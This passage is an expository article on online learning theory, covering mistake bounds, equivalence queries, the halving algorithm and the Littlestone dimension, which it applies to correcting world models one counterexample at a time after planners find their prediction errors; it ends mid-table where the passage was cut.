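# Mistake bounds and equivalence queries: when correcting a model one counterexample at a time must end

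## The correction loop as a game between a learner and a planner

A world model is a program or neural network that predicts what an agent's actions will do. A planner searches the model for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome, and the agent then carries out that sequence. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search tends to find the error, because overestimating a plan's outcome raises its rank just as real merit does. Someone corrects the model, the planner searches again, and the loop repeats. Results from two branches of learning theory in the 1980s show whether this loop must end and after how many corrections, although they don't mention planners. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) counts the wrong predictions a learner makes before it stops making them. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) counts the complete models a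 learner has to propose before one is right. Both counts depend on the set of models that the learner treats as possibly true.

The correction loop has to deal with cases like the one in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which tested a world model called DINO-WM on Wall, a task where an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new candidates resembling those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. Its plan reached the goal in 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations but in only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. On one problem, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent that executed it ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

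Tian and colleagues traced these failures to the training data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves one. The network had learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action shifts the position, and the failing plans contained oversized actions that relied on this error. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some iteration had solved. Fine-tuning the network on corrected labels reduced that to 5% and raised success to 82%. The same fine-tuning on the old labels reached only 42% success on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came mostly from the corrected labels rather than the extra training.

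That repair applied to the whole data set at once. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, came closer to the correction loop. Their robot arm has to pick up a cube, and one of their models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They ran the planner, collected its failed runs, fine-tuned the model on them and retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. The phantom grasps became much rarer but did not disappear, and they wrote that the question of when such exploitation recurs "remains open".

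### From a failed plan to a counterexample

The model is a function $h$ that takes a situation and an action, together written $x$, and outputs the next situation. The learner is trying to match the true behaviour, which is another function $c$, called the target. A counterexample is an input $x$ for which $h(x) \neq c(x)$, given together with the correct answer $c(x)$.

An exploit is a plan that does better in the model than in reality because the model is wrong somewhere along it. Every exploit contains a counterexample. When the plan is run in the model and in the world from the same starting situation, both runs take the same first action. As long as the model's predictions match reality, the two runs stay in the same situation and take the same next action. If the predictions matched at every step, the runs would be identical and would earn the same score, assuming one rule scores both.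 (If the model also predicts the reward, the reward counts as part of its output.) Since an exploit scores higher in the model, some prediction must be wrong, and the situation and action at the first wrong prediction are the counterexample. The agent has just observed what really happens there, which supplies the correct answer.

It matters that this is the *first* such step because, after it, the model makes predictions about situations that the world never reached. A later difference between the two runs may be a result of the early error rather than a new error.

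The converse is false, because a model can be wrong about a thousand inputs without producing an exploit if no attractive plan passes through any of them.

Some working systems already pair a learner with a planner in this way. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A language model writes the world model as a Python program, and a planner runs the program forward to search for a route to reward. If the route fails in the real game, the failure yields what Courtis and colleagues call a "goal-relevant counterexample". When an observation doesn't match the prediction, the agent stops the plan and spends a short period collecting related mismatches. The language model then has to revise the program to agree with the recorded transitions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system cleared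 20 of the 25 public games.

### What the learner takes to be possible

The hypothesis class, written $H$, is the set of models that the learner treats as possibly true. If the only unknown in the Wall task were the distance the agent covers per unit of action, and that distance were either one or two, $H$ would have two members. Any plan that moved the agent would then correct a learner that had submitted the wrong one, and after that single counterexample the planner would have no error left to exploit. The actual network's class contains every function that some setting of its weights can express. Much of the theory concerns classes between these extremes.

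A setting is realizable if the target belongs to the class. This is a strong assumption about physics. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) treats both this case and the one where the answers need not come from any member of the class. In the second case, a finite count of mistakes is no longer a sensible goal, and the learner can only hope to keep up with the best member. For any class with more than one member, the learner can fall behind by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

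In the realizable case, each counterexample rules out some members of the class. The members that agree with every counterexample so far form the version space, which always contains the target. A consistent learner always submits a member of the version space. OPINE-World tries to do this by requiring its program to reproduce past transitions before the planner may use it.

A proper learner may submit only models from the class. A consistent learner is therefore proper, but a proper learner need not be consistent, since it may resubmit a model that has already been refuted. An improper learner may submit any function, such as a majority vote of the version space on each input, and that function may fall outside the class. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learning a ranking from pairs that the learner has put in the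 wrong order. A majority vote over the remaining rankings can place A above B, B above C and C above A, which may be a good guess about the individual pairs but is not a ranking.

### The two protocols

Littlestone's game runs through a sequence of trials, with one target for the whole sequence:

1. The learner receives an input $x$.
2. The learner predicts the answer, 0 or 1.
3. The learner hears whether the prediction was right.

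An adversary chooses the inputs and their order. The mistake bound of a learner $A$ is the largest number of wrong predictions it can be forced to make, over all targets in the class and all input sequences. The best possible bound for the class is the smallest that any learner achieves:

$$\mathrm{opt}(H) = \min_A \; \max_{c \in H} \; \max_{x_1, x_2, \dots} \; (\text{number of mistakes } A \text{ makes}).$$

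The mistake bound holds wherever the inputs come from, which is why it is useful against a planner. But as Littlestone points out, no one can predict when the mistakes will come. The planner may repeat one harmless input a million times before turning to inputs the learner cannot yet handle, so a long run without mistakes is no evidence that the learner has made all the mistakes it will make.

In Angluin's game, which goes back to a paper of hers from 1987, the learner has to show its whole hand:

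1. The learner submits a complete model $h$.
2. If $h$ equals the target everywhere, the reply is yes and the game ends.
3. Otherwise the reply is no, together with an input on which $h$ and the target disagree.

The submission is called an equivalence query. Angluin illustrates it with poker. The target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner submits "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". One counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the description but loses. Another is a queen-high hand against a jack-high one, where the first hand does not fit but wins. The learner does not choose which counterexample it gets, and a method succeeds only if it works for every choice. Her framework also has membership queries, in which the learner picks an input and asks for the target's answer on it.

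In the correction loop, the learner makes an equivalence query by handing the simulator to the planner. If the planner finds an exploit, the answer is "no", and if it finds nothing wrong, the result is treated as a "yes".

### Why the two counts agree

If the learner may submit any function as its model, the worst-case number of equivalence queries in Angluin's game is almost the same as the worst-case number of mistakes in Littlestone's. This holds even though Angluin's adversary seems to have an advantage, since it sees the entire model before choosing a counterexample, whereas Littlestone's learner commits to a prediction on only one input at a time. Littlestone proved the result by showing how to convert each kind of learner into the other.

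Suppose a deterministic online learner $A$ makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence of inputs labelled by the target. At any moment, $A$ defines a complete model $h$, where $h(x)$ is the answer $A$ would give if $x$ came next. (We can find $h(x)$ by running a copy of $A$ on $x$ and then discarding the copy.) We submit $h$ as an equivalence query and stop if the reply is yes. If the reply is a counterexample $x$, we give $x$ to $A$ as its next input. $A$ answers $h(x)$, which is wrong, so we tell it the right answer and submit the model it now defines. Each counterexample causes one mistake by $A$, so there are at most $M$ counterexamples and at most $M+1$ queries, including the one that gets a yes.

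In the other direction, suppose a query algorithm $B$ identifies any target in the class with at most $Q$ queries. A learner can predict with the first model $B$ submits, pausing $B$ until a prediction is wrong. After each mistake, the learner gives $B$ that input as a counterexample and predicts with the next model $B$ submits. Each mistake rejects a different query, so the learner makes at most $Q$ mistakes. When $B$ halts, it has identified the target, so no mistakes follow.

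The predictor built in this second way is conservative, meaning that it changes its model only after a mistake. Converting $A$ to a query algorithm and back gives a conservative version of $A$ with the same mistake bound $M$, because at most $M$ of the $M+1$ queries return a counterexample, and only those become mistakes. So a conservative learner can match the best possible worst-case mistake count. In the correction loop, the guarantee doesn't require changing the simulator after runs that go as predicted, though learning from those runs may well help in practice.

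The condition that any function may be submitted matters because the model that $A$ carries may lie outside the class. Angluin forbids such submissions for most of her paper, and her lower bounds depend on the ban. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, deal with this by distinguishing the set of functions that might be true from the set that the learner may use. The translation leaves both sets unchanged, so the query algorithm is proper if and only if the online learner is.

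A simulator predicts the next situation, and there are far more than two possibilities. Both halves of the proof still hold, provided each counterexample comes with the correct answer. If the learner is told only that it was wrong, as when users flag a chatbot's reply without saying what it should have been, the number of counterexamples can rise considerably. Braverman and colleagues found classes with $k$ possible answers on which it rises by a factor of about $k \log k$, even against an adversary milder than Angluin's. A planner's learner avoids this increase because the real run shows what happened.

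### How the loop can turn out

In the best case, the bound is uniform, meaning that one number limits the counterexamples for every target in the class. The two-member version of the Wall task has a uniform bound of 1. Lu notes that for two-valued answers, the smallest uniform bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class, roughly the largest number of questions that can be asked in a row with both answers still possible each time.

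A target-dependent bound is finite for each target, but no single number works for all targets. Suppose a shelf holds every load below $t$ kilograms and collapses at $t$ or more, where $t$ and the loads are whole numbers and the learner doesn't know $t$. The learner first guesses that the limit is 1, and after each counterexample raises the guess by as little as it can. Every counterexample is then a load that the learner predicted would collapse the shelf but that the shelf held. The guess therefore rises by at least 1 each time and never passes $t$, so there are at most $t-1$ counterexamples. If the true limit is 5, there are at most four; if it is a billion, there may be very many. A cleverer learner can do better on large limits, but none can guarantee one bound for all of them. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses this class, thresholds on the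 whole numbers, as its example of one with no uniform bound.

Lu proved that a target-dependent bound exists exactly when the class can be split into a numbered list of subclasses, each with its own uniform bound. One direction of the proof is short, because if a learner has a limit for each target, the targets with limit $n$ can form subclass $n$.

The loop can also end on every run even though nobody could bound the number of mistakes beforehand, not even someone who knew the target. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class that behaves this way, which can be pictured as a search for a fault. One point on a line is faulty, and it may be any real number. An input is a finite batch of points, and the answer is whether the faulty point is in the batch. The learner says no until that answer is wrong, which shows that the faulty point is in the current batch. If the batch holds 500 points, the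 learner can try them one at a time and make at most 499 more mistakes. The number of mistakes is therefore always finite, but knowing the faulty point doesn't bound it, because the adversary can put that point in as large a batch as it likes.

No learner can guarantee a separate mistake limit for each fault. By Lu's theorem, such a learner exists only if the line can be split into a numbered list of subclasses, each with a uniform bound. The line has too many points for every subclass on the list to be finite, so at least one contains infinitely many points. From that subclass the adversary picks $2^n$ points, numbers them in binary, and forms $n$ batches, with the $j$-th batch holding the points whose $j$-th digit is 1. Every pattern of $n$ answers then fits one of the points, so the adversary can call the learner wrong $n$ times in a row. Since this works for every $n$, that subclass has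 no uniform bound.

The last possibility is that counterexamples never stop. If the shelf's limit can be any real number and loads can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. Bousquet and colleagues proved that either some learner makes finitely many mistakes on every run, or the adversary can make every learner wrong in every round. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) gives the same result for more than two possible answers, which is the form needed for a simulator.

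In this version of the dichotomy, the adversary need not choose a target at the start, as long as its answers so far always fit some member of the class. This freedom doesn't affect uniform bounds, because after a finite run the adversary can name a member that fits, and against a deterministic learner it could have named that member at the start. It does matter over an endless run. Suppose the shelf's limit is a fraction. An adversary that keeps postponing its choice can force a mistake every round, closing in on a number that may not be a fraction. Lu shows that if the adversary has to fix the limit first, there is a target-dependent bound, since the fractions can be numbered and the true one has a definite place in the list. With real-valued limits, the counterexamples are endless under either rule.

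*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no general procedure can read the description of a class and determine whether the number of corrections is uniformly bounded, or whether it is finite on every run, so each class has to be analyzed separately.

### Where the game is cleaner than a laboratory

In both games, the same situation and action always lead to the same result, and the learner observes that result without error. A model like DINO-WM predicts a long list of image features and is very unlikely ever to get the whole list exactly right. If an exact match were required, nearly every step of every run would be a counterexample. Any real use of the theory therefore needs a tolerance for prediction error, which changes the counts.

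The game also assumes that the target stays fixed. A gripper that wears down over a month is, strictly, a different target by the end, and counterexamples from the first week may exclude the now-correct hypothesis from the version space.

The third idealisation concerns the search for errors. An equivalence query gets a yes only if the model is right everywhere, whereas a planner tries finitely many plans and searches only for errors that make some plan look better than it is. The mistake bound still applies because it holds for *every* choice of counterexamples, so an upper limit on counterexamples is also an upper limit on exploits. Lower bounds do not carry over so easily, because a planner may be unable to make the moves that the worst adversary would. The final guarantee is also lost, since the model may still be wrong when the planner finds no exploit.

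Angluin considered replacing the perfect reply with a test on random inputs, using more inputs for each new submission and accepting the model if it passes. An accepted model is very likely to be right on all but a small fraction of inputs drawn in the same way. But a planner finds its inputs by search, and its search can lead it to the ones the model gets wrong.

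## A finite list of candidate simulators: majority vote against simple refitting

The easiest hypothesis class to analyze is a finite list. Suppose a simulator has three unknown settings, such as friction, load and motor strength, and an engineer allows 100 values for each. That gives $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ candidate simulators, and we assume for now that one of them is true. Every counterexample shortens the list, so the loop must end, but how soon depends on which models the learner submits.

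### Refitting

The obvious method is a consistent learner, which submits any surviving candidate and replaces it when a counterexample refutes it. Each mistake rules out at least the submitted candidate and never the true one, so with $N$ candidates this refitting makes at most $N-1$ mistakes. Hsu (2020), in *Notes for COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017*, gives this bound for what he calls the Consistent Expert algorithm.

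An adversary can force all $N-1$ failures. For example, an agent may be in a room with $N$ doors, exactly one of them unlocked. In candidate $i$, only door $i$ opens. When the learner submits a candidate, the planner sends the agent to the door that opens in it. If that door is locked, the learner rules out just that candidate. The agent may therefore reach the unlocked door only after $N-1$ failed plans. Each failed plan exploits an error in the submitted candidate, so the lower bound holds when a planner supplies the counterexamples as well as when the worst adversary does. Angluin proved the bound with binary strings in place of doors. She also showed that membership queries don't help here, since testing a door may again rule out only one candidate.

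Refitting does much better when the inputs are random. Hsu shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that agrees with $n$ random examples has an error rate of at most $\ln(N/\delta)/n$. For a million candidates, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1.8%. But the bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by a planner. In a room with a million doors, a wrong candidate is wrong about only two, and the planner sends the agent to one of those two.

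### The halving algorithm

Littlestone describes a learner that uses all the surviving candidates at once:

1. Put all $N$ candidates on a list.
2. Given an input, run every candidate on the list and predict the answer that most of them give, with a fixed rule for ties.
3. On hearing the correct answer, strike out every candidate that gave a different one.
4. Go on to the next input with the shortened list.

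To submit a whole model, the learner submits the function that returns the majority's answer on every input.

The proof of the bound is short. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the list voted for the wrong answer, and step 3 removes them. After $M$ mistakes at most $N/2^M$ candidates remain. The true candidate is always among them, so $N/2^M \geq 1$, which gives

$$M \leq \lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor.$$

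The brackets mean rounding down, since mistakes come in whole numbers.

A simulator has more than two possible answers, so the most popular one may get far less than half the votes. Hsu notes that the mistake bound still holds. After a mistake, the learner keeps only the candidates that gave the correct answer. That answer got no more votes than the one the learner chose, so at most half the candidates remain.

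### Eight candidates, three counterexamples

Eight simulators disagree about which of four routes a robot can use to leave a room:

| Candidate | Ramp | Gap | Ledge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes | yes |
| F | no | yes | no | no |
| G | no | no | yes | no |
| H | no | no | no | yes |

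Suppose H is true and a tied vote counts as "yes". Each of the four routes starts with four of the eight votes, so the voted model has them all open.

The planner tries the ramp and the robot slides back, which rules out A, B, C and D. Among E, F, G and H, the gap, the ledge and the tunnel each have two votes out of four, so all three stay open in the model. The planner tries the gap and the robot fails again, which rules out E and F. G and H disagree about both the ledge and the tunnel, so the model keeps both open. The planner tries the ledge, which fails and rules out G. Only H is left, and the tunnel works. The learner has made three mistakes, which is $\log_2 8$.

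Refitting would have done equally well here, because every route still in doubt splits the remaining candidates evenly, so any counterexample removes half of them. With eight doors in place of these four routes, refitting could have made seven mistakes. The vote's advantage is that its bound doesn't depend on how the candidates disagree. For the engineer's million simulators, the vote makes at most 19 mistakes, since $2^{19}$ is 524,288 and $2^{20}$ is more than a million, while refitting can make 999,999. Doubling the list adds one mistake to the vote's bound and a million to refitting's.

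### What the vote costs

Majority vote has to run every surviving candidate on every input. The planner in the Wall task scores 9,000 action sequences for each plan, so with a million survivors the first plan alone would take nine billion simulated runs. Angluin calls an explicit list of survivors "infeasible for most domains". Hsu points out that refitting can do without the list because it needs only a procedure that finds one candidate that fits the data.

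Sometimes a shortcut can replace voting over the full list. Suppose an action succeeds exactly when it meets every requirement on some unknown sublist of 40 possible requirements. There are $2^{40}$ sublists, about 1.1 trillion. The learner starts with all 40 requirements and predicts success only for an action that meets every requirement it still has. If an action succeeds when the learner predicted failure, the learner deletes the requirements that the action did not meet.

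This gives the same predictions as the majority vote, with ties counted as failure. When an action meets every remaining requirement, all surviving sublists predict success. When it fails some requirement $c$, each surviving sublist without $c$ can be paired with a survivor that adds only $c$ and so predicts failure, which means at least half the votes are for failure. Each mistake deletes at least one requirement, so there are at most 40 mistakes. Angluin proved this for a broader class, in which a requirement can be a choice between up to $k$ conditions.

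This learner errs only by predicting failure for plans that would have succeeded, so a planner that carries out only plans with a good predicted outcome will never run into a mistake. The same happens with the doors, where a majority vote over three or more candidates predicts that every door is locked. The planner then has no exploit to find, but it can't find a way out either. Someone has to try an action that the model predicts will fail before the model can improve.

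Another way to avoid the list is to estimate the vote. Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, imagine a gambler who bets on every game of a round-robin tournament in which the higher-ranked team always wins. With 100 teams there are 4,950 games and about $10^{158}$ possible rankings, and halving loses at most 524 bets. For each game, their algorithm estimates how many of the rankings consistent with the results so far favour each team. Each ranking corresponds to an equal slice of a high-dimensional cube, so the algorithm can estimate the number of rankings by using randomized methods to estimate the volume they fill.

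An estimate can be slightly off and put the learner in the minority, but this does little harm. Goldman and colleagues proved that if every prediction agrees with at least a fraction $\varphi$ of the survivors, where $\varphi$ is at most one half, the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\varphi}}.$$

With a million candidates and $\varphi = 0.4$, the bound rises from 19 to 27. Their ranking algorithm runs in polynomial time, though they admit it is complicated and the exponent is "somewhat large".

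### A vote that no candidate would endorse

In the four-route example, no candidate had all four routes open, yet the voted model did. The cycle that Braverman and colleagues describe, with A above B, B above C and C above A, shows why this can matter. Three rankings are enough to produce it:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three rankings agree with each step of the cycle, so the majority vote has no top item for a planner to find. Braverman and colleagues say a user would reject such a cyclic answer as a hallucination. They prefer a learner that stays within the class, partly for this reason and partly because a single candidate takes less computation to run and is easier to interpret.

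How often this happens depends on the list. The example leaves out three of the six possible rankings. If the learner starts from all rankings and each counterexample is a comparison between two items, a cycle needs at least nine items, according to *Linear Extension Majority Cycles in Height-1 Orders* (1990). De Loof, De Baets and De Meyer (2014), in *Cycle-Free Cuts of Mutual Rank Probability Relations*, searched every case with up to 13 items. Each cycle they found had at least one comparison on which the majority was below 51%. The learner could break such a cycle by reversing its prediction on that comparison. The new prediction would still agree with more than 49% of the surviving rankings, so by the result of Goldman and colleagues the mistake bound would barely change. Cycles are therefore rare and easy to repair for rankings of up to 13 items, but this isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary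 list of simulators.

### Fewer mistakes than the logarithm

The number $\log_2 N$ is only an upper limit. With a million doors it allows 19 mistakes, but halving makes at most one, because "all locked" is wrong only about the unlocked door, and that counterexample identifies the true candidate.

Halving itself can also fall short of the best learner. Littlestone's example has nine candidates and eight inputs:

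| Candidate | Inputs 1 to 5 | Input 6 | Input 7 | Input 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes only on the input with its own number | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose candidate 9 is true and halving counts ties as "no". On input 6 the candidates vote five to four for "no", which is wrong. Candidates 6 to 9 remain and tie on input 7, so halving makes a second mistake. The candidates still left then tie on input 8, which leads to a third mistake.

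A better learner says "yes" on input 6, against the majority. If that is wrong, candidates 1 to 5 remain. They have the same structure as the five doors, so they can cause only one more mistake. If it is right, candidates 6 to 9 remain and can cause two mistakes. Littlestone also checked the other inputs and found that this learner never makes more than two mistakes, whatever order the inputs come in. It compares groups of candidates by how many further mistakes each could cause, while halving compares only their sizes. Littlestone proved that this rule always attains the best possible mistake bound, the Littlestone dimension.

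### Trillions of rule sets, thousands of meanings

$N$ should count only candidates that differ in some prediction, so two simulators with different code but identical behaviour count as one. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) use this in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* to sharpen the halving bound for learning logical rules. In one of their examples, a teacher has caught one of five students cheating, and cheating may spread along five friendships, in either direction. That makes ten possible rules and 1,024 sets of rules. But a rule has no effect unless cheating reaches the student it starts from, and the 1,024 sets produce only ten different groups of cheaters. Halving over the groups makes at most three mistakes, whereas counting rule sets gives a bound of ten.

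Tiwari and colleagues did the same with a historical network of 15 Florentine families linked by 20 marriages. A learner has to work out which families an unknown set of rules would reach from the Medici. The 40 possible rules give about 1.1 trillion rule sets but only 4,104 distinct outcomes, so halving makes at most 12 mistakes. In 300 runs with the families in random order, it averaged 5.3 mistakes and never made more than 10. The reduction in the list is more impressive than the bound of 12, since there are only 14 other families to ask about and so at most 14 mistakes to make. A larger network, of 366 concepts from the WordNet dictionary, has nearly $10^{91}$ outcomes. The researchers still computed the vote exactly, by working through the tree of concepts without listing the outcomes.

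Their experiments also show what happens when the feedback is unreliable. They flipped each answer with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. In every run halving struck out the true candidate and eventually emptied its list, after which it did little better than guessing. The usual remedy is to reduce a candidate's weight in the vote after an error and never delete it. If the weight is halved each time and the best candidate on the list makes $K$ errors, Hsu shows that the learner makes at most

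$$\frac{K + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)}$$

mistakes, which comes to 72 for a million candidates and $K = 10$. With a related weighting scheme and 10% of the answers flipped, Tiwari and colleagues got the error rate on the Florentine network down to 0.4% by the last quarter of the run, measured against the true answers. But $K$ counts disagreements with the flipped answers as well, so it keeps growing for as long as the feedback contains errors, and no fixed number then limits the corrections.

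## A threshold on a line: one unknown number and endless counterexamples

The halving bound of $\log_2 N$ applies only to a finite list of hypotheses, but many physical quantities can take any value in a range. Suppose a beam holds every load below some limit $\theta$ and fails at $\theta$ or more. The learner knows only that $\theta$ is a real number between 0 and 1,000 kg, so each hypothesis is a guess at $\theta$. Although only one number is unknown, an adversary can keep giving the learner counterexamples forever, as with the shelf.

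### The adversary's binary search

Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, describe how. The adversary always asks about the load halfway between the heaviest one that has held and the lightest one that has failed. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite. A game might begin like this:

| Round | Load | Prediction | Answer | The limit now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
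| 1 | 500 kg | holds | fails | 0 and 500 kg |
| 2 | 250 kg | fails | holds | 250 and 500 kg |
| 3 | 375 kg | fails | holds | 375 and 500 kg |
| 4 | 437.5 kg | holds | fails | 375 and 437.5 kg |

After 20 rounds the interval is about a gram wide, but it still contains infinitely many possible limits, so the adversary can continue. A cleverer learner does no better, because the adversary answers the opposite of whatever the learner predicts.

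Against a deterministic learner, the adversary could even have fixed the limit before the game. It can find such a limit by keeping, after each answer, only the middle third of the half that still fits. After a failure at 500 kg, for instance, it keeps the limits from about 167 to 333 kg and tests 250 kg next. These intervals, endpoints included, lie one inside the other, so they share a point, which is above zero because the whole first interval is. If the beam's limit is that point, the learner is wrong in every round. Plain halving doesn't guarantee such a limit, because if the learner always predicts "holds", the failing loads sink towards zero and no positive limit fits the whole endless run.

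A planner can supply all these counterexamples only if both kinds of error are worth exploiting. The planner exploits loads that the model wrongly predicts will hold when the job is to carry a load, and loads that it wrongly predicts will fail when the job is to break the beam, as in a demolition. If the job is always to carry a load, a cautious learner makes far fewer mistakes. It starts with a limit of 1,000 kg, and whenever a load $x$ breaks the beam, it lowers the limit to $x/2$. Each exploit at least halves the modelled limit, and exploits stop once that limit is no higher than the true limit $\theta$, so there are fewer than $1 + \log_2(1000/\theta)$ of them. If the true limit is 10 kg, there are at most seven. The final model is still useful, because it permits loads up to at least half the true limit. The bound is target-dependent, since a weaker beam allows more exploits.

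### Easy to learn from random loads

The difficulty comes from the choice of loads. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a standard measure of how hard the class is to learn from random data. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. A single load of 300 kg may hold or fail, depending on the limit. With loads of 300 and 600 kg, no limit makes the lighter one fail and the heavier one hold. The class of limits therefore has VC dimension 1, although it is infinite.

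Suppose the loads arrive at random and the learner adopts any limit between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that failed. It is then wrong only about loads between its guess and the true limit. For its error rate to exceed 1%, the sample must have missed either the 1% of loads just below the true limit or the 1% just above it. With 530 loads, the chance of that is at most $2 \times 0.99^{530}$, less than 1%. The number of loads required stays the same however finely the possible limits are spaced, as Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) note in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*. If an adversary chooses the 530 loads instead, the learner can make 530 mistakes.

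### Mistake trees

A measure for the adversarial game has to let each question depend on the earlier answers. Suppose the adversary may use only seven test loads, numbered 1 to 7 from lightest to heaviest. There are then eight distinguishable limits, where limit 8 means that the beam holds all seven loads. The adversary's plan is a tree:

```
                           load 4
                  fails /          \ holds
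                 load 2              load 6
            fails /  \ holds    fails /  \ holds
            load 1    load 3    load 5    load 7
            /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
  limit:   1     2   3     4   5     6   7     8
```

The adversary starts at the top and moves left when it declares that the beam failed and right when it declares that the beam held. Each of the eight paths ends at a limit that agrees with every answer along it. Learning theorists call such a diagram a mistake tree, and a class shatters the tree if each path has a hypothesis in the class that fits it. The Littlestone dimension of a class, written $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$, is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. If the class shatters complete trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite. A class with one member has dimension 0.

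"Complete" means every path has the full length. If the adversary asked about loads 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the path on which everything holds would be seven questions long, but every other path would end at the first failure. The learner could predict "holds" each time and make only one mistake.

The VC dimension corresponds to a special kind of tree in which all branches at the same level use the same input, so the Littlestone dimension is at least as large. For the seven loads, the Littlestone dimension is 3, while the VC dimension is still 1. With real-valued limits, binary search can extend the tree to any depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

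### Why the dimension equals the mistake bound

The lower-bound half of Littlestone's theorem uses an adversary with a shattered tree of depth $d$. The adversary asks about the input at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and follows the branch for the opposite answer to the next input. After $d$ questions the learner has made $d$ mistakes, and some hypothesis fits all the answers because the class shatters the tree.

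The upper bound comes from the rule that beat halving in the nine-candidate example, now known as the Standard Optimal Algorithm:

1. Given an input $x$, split the version space into the hypotheses that answer 0 and those that answer 1.
2. Compute the Littlestone dimension of each group, counting an empty group as $-1$.
3. Predict the answer of the group with the larger dimension.
4. On hearing the correct answer, keep only the group that gave it.

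Suppose the version space has dimension $d$. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because then each would shatter a tree of depth $d$, and the version space would shatter the tree of depth $d+1$ formed by joining them under a node labelled $x$. So the group with the smaller dimension, or either group if they tie, has dimension at most $d-1$. The algorithm keeps that group when it makes a mistake, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 only one hypothesis remains, since two different ones would disagree on some input and shatter a tree of depth 1. The algorithm therefore makes at most $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes.

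The adversary can force fewer mistakes if it chooses a question badly. If the adversary first asks about load 3 on the seven-load beam, limits 1, 2 and 3 predict failure, and together they have dimension 1. The other five limits have dimension 2, so the algorithm predicts "holds". If the adversary answers that the beam fails, the algorithm has made a mistake, but the dimension drops from 3 to 1, so the adversary can force only one more.

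### Grids, tolerances and announced tests

For any grid, the possible limits always form an unbroken run, and a load splits the run in two. The smaller part contains at most half the limits, so the adversary can force one more mistake only if the run is twice as long. With $m$ grid points there are $m+1$ limits, and the dimension is

$$\lfloor \log_2(m+1) \rfloor.$$

Daga and Ramu give this proof in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) and credit the result to Maass and Turán. The bound is 9 mistakes for 1,000 loads spaced a kilogram apart, 19 for a million loads a gram apart, and 29 for a billion loads a milligram apart. Adding a new load in the middle of every gap, including the gaps at the two ends, doubles the number of possible limits and raises the bound by exactly one.

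A tolerance has the same effect without restricting the loads. Suppose a wrong prediction counts only if the load is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true limit. The learner guesses the midpoint of the interval that still contains the limit. Each mistake at least halves the interval and makes the load just tested one of its endpoints. If the mistake counts, that endpoint is more than $\varepsilon$ from the limit, so the interval is still wider than $\varepsilon$. Over a range of length $L$, the learner therefore makes fewer than $\log_2(L/\varepsilon)$ mistakes that count. With a tolerance of 1 kg on the 1,000 kg range, that means at most nine, and halving the tolerance raises the logarithm by one.

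A third remedy is to announce the tests in advance. If the learner knows the 365 loads that the beam will face this year, only the position of the real-valued limit among them matters. There are 366 positions, so halving makes at most eight mistakes. A small VC dimension does help against an adversary when the inputs are known, because a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most about $T^v$ patterns of answers on $T$ known inputs, and a majority vote over the patterns makes on the order of $v \log T$ mistakes. In *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) attribute this bound to Kakade and Kalai. The bound would apply to a planner that picks from a fixed library of plans, provided the learner also has the library and the plans can lead to only a limited number of situations.

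Randomising the learner's guesses helps less. If the adversary cannot foresee the coin tosses, a randomised learner can halve the expected number of mistakes, from 3 to 1.5 on the seven-load beam. Daga and Ramu proved that it can do no better when the number of possible limits is a power of two. With a real-valued limit, the expected number of mistakes still grows without bound.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

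Many rules have more than one cut-off. A machine may shake dangerously when its speed lies in some unknown band, and the learner has to find both ends. Two binary searches over $m$ speeds suggest about $2\log_2 m$ mistakes. Until recently, the number of mistakes was known only up to constant factors. Daga and Ramu found the exact value in November 2026 and checked the formula in the proof assistant Lean. The table shows how many test points the adversary needs to force a given number of mistakes.

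| Mistakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
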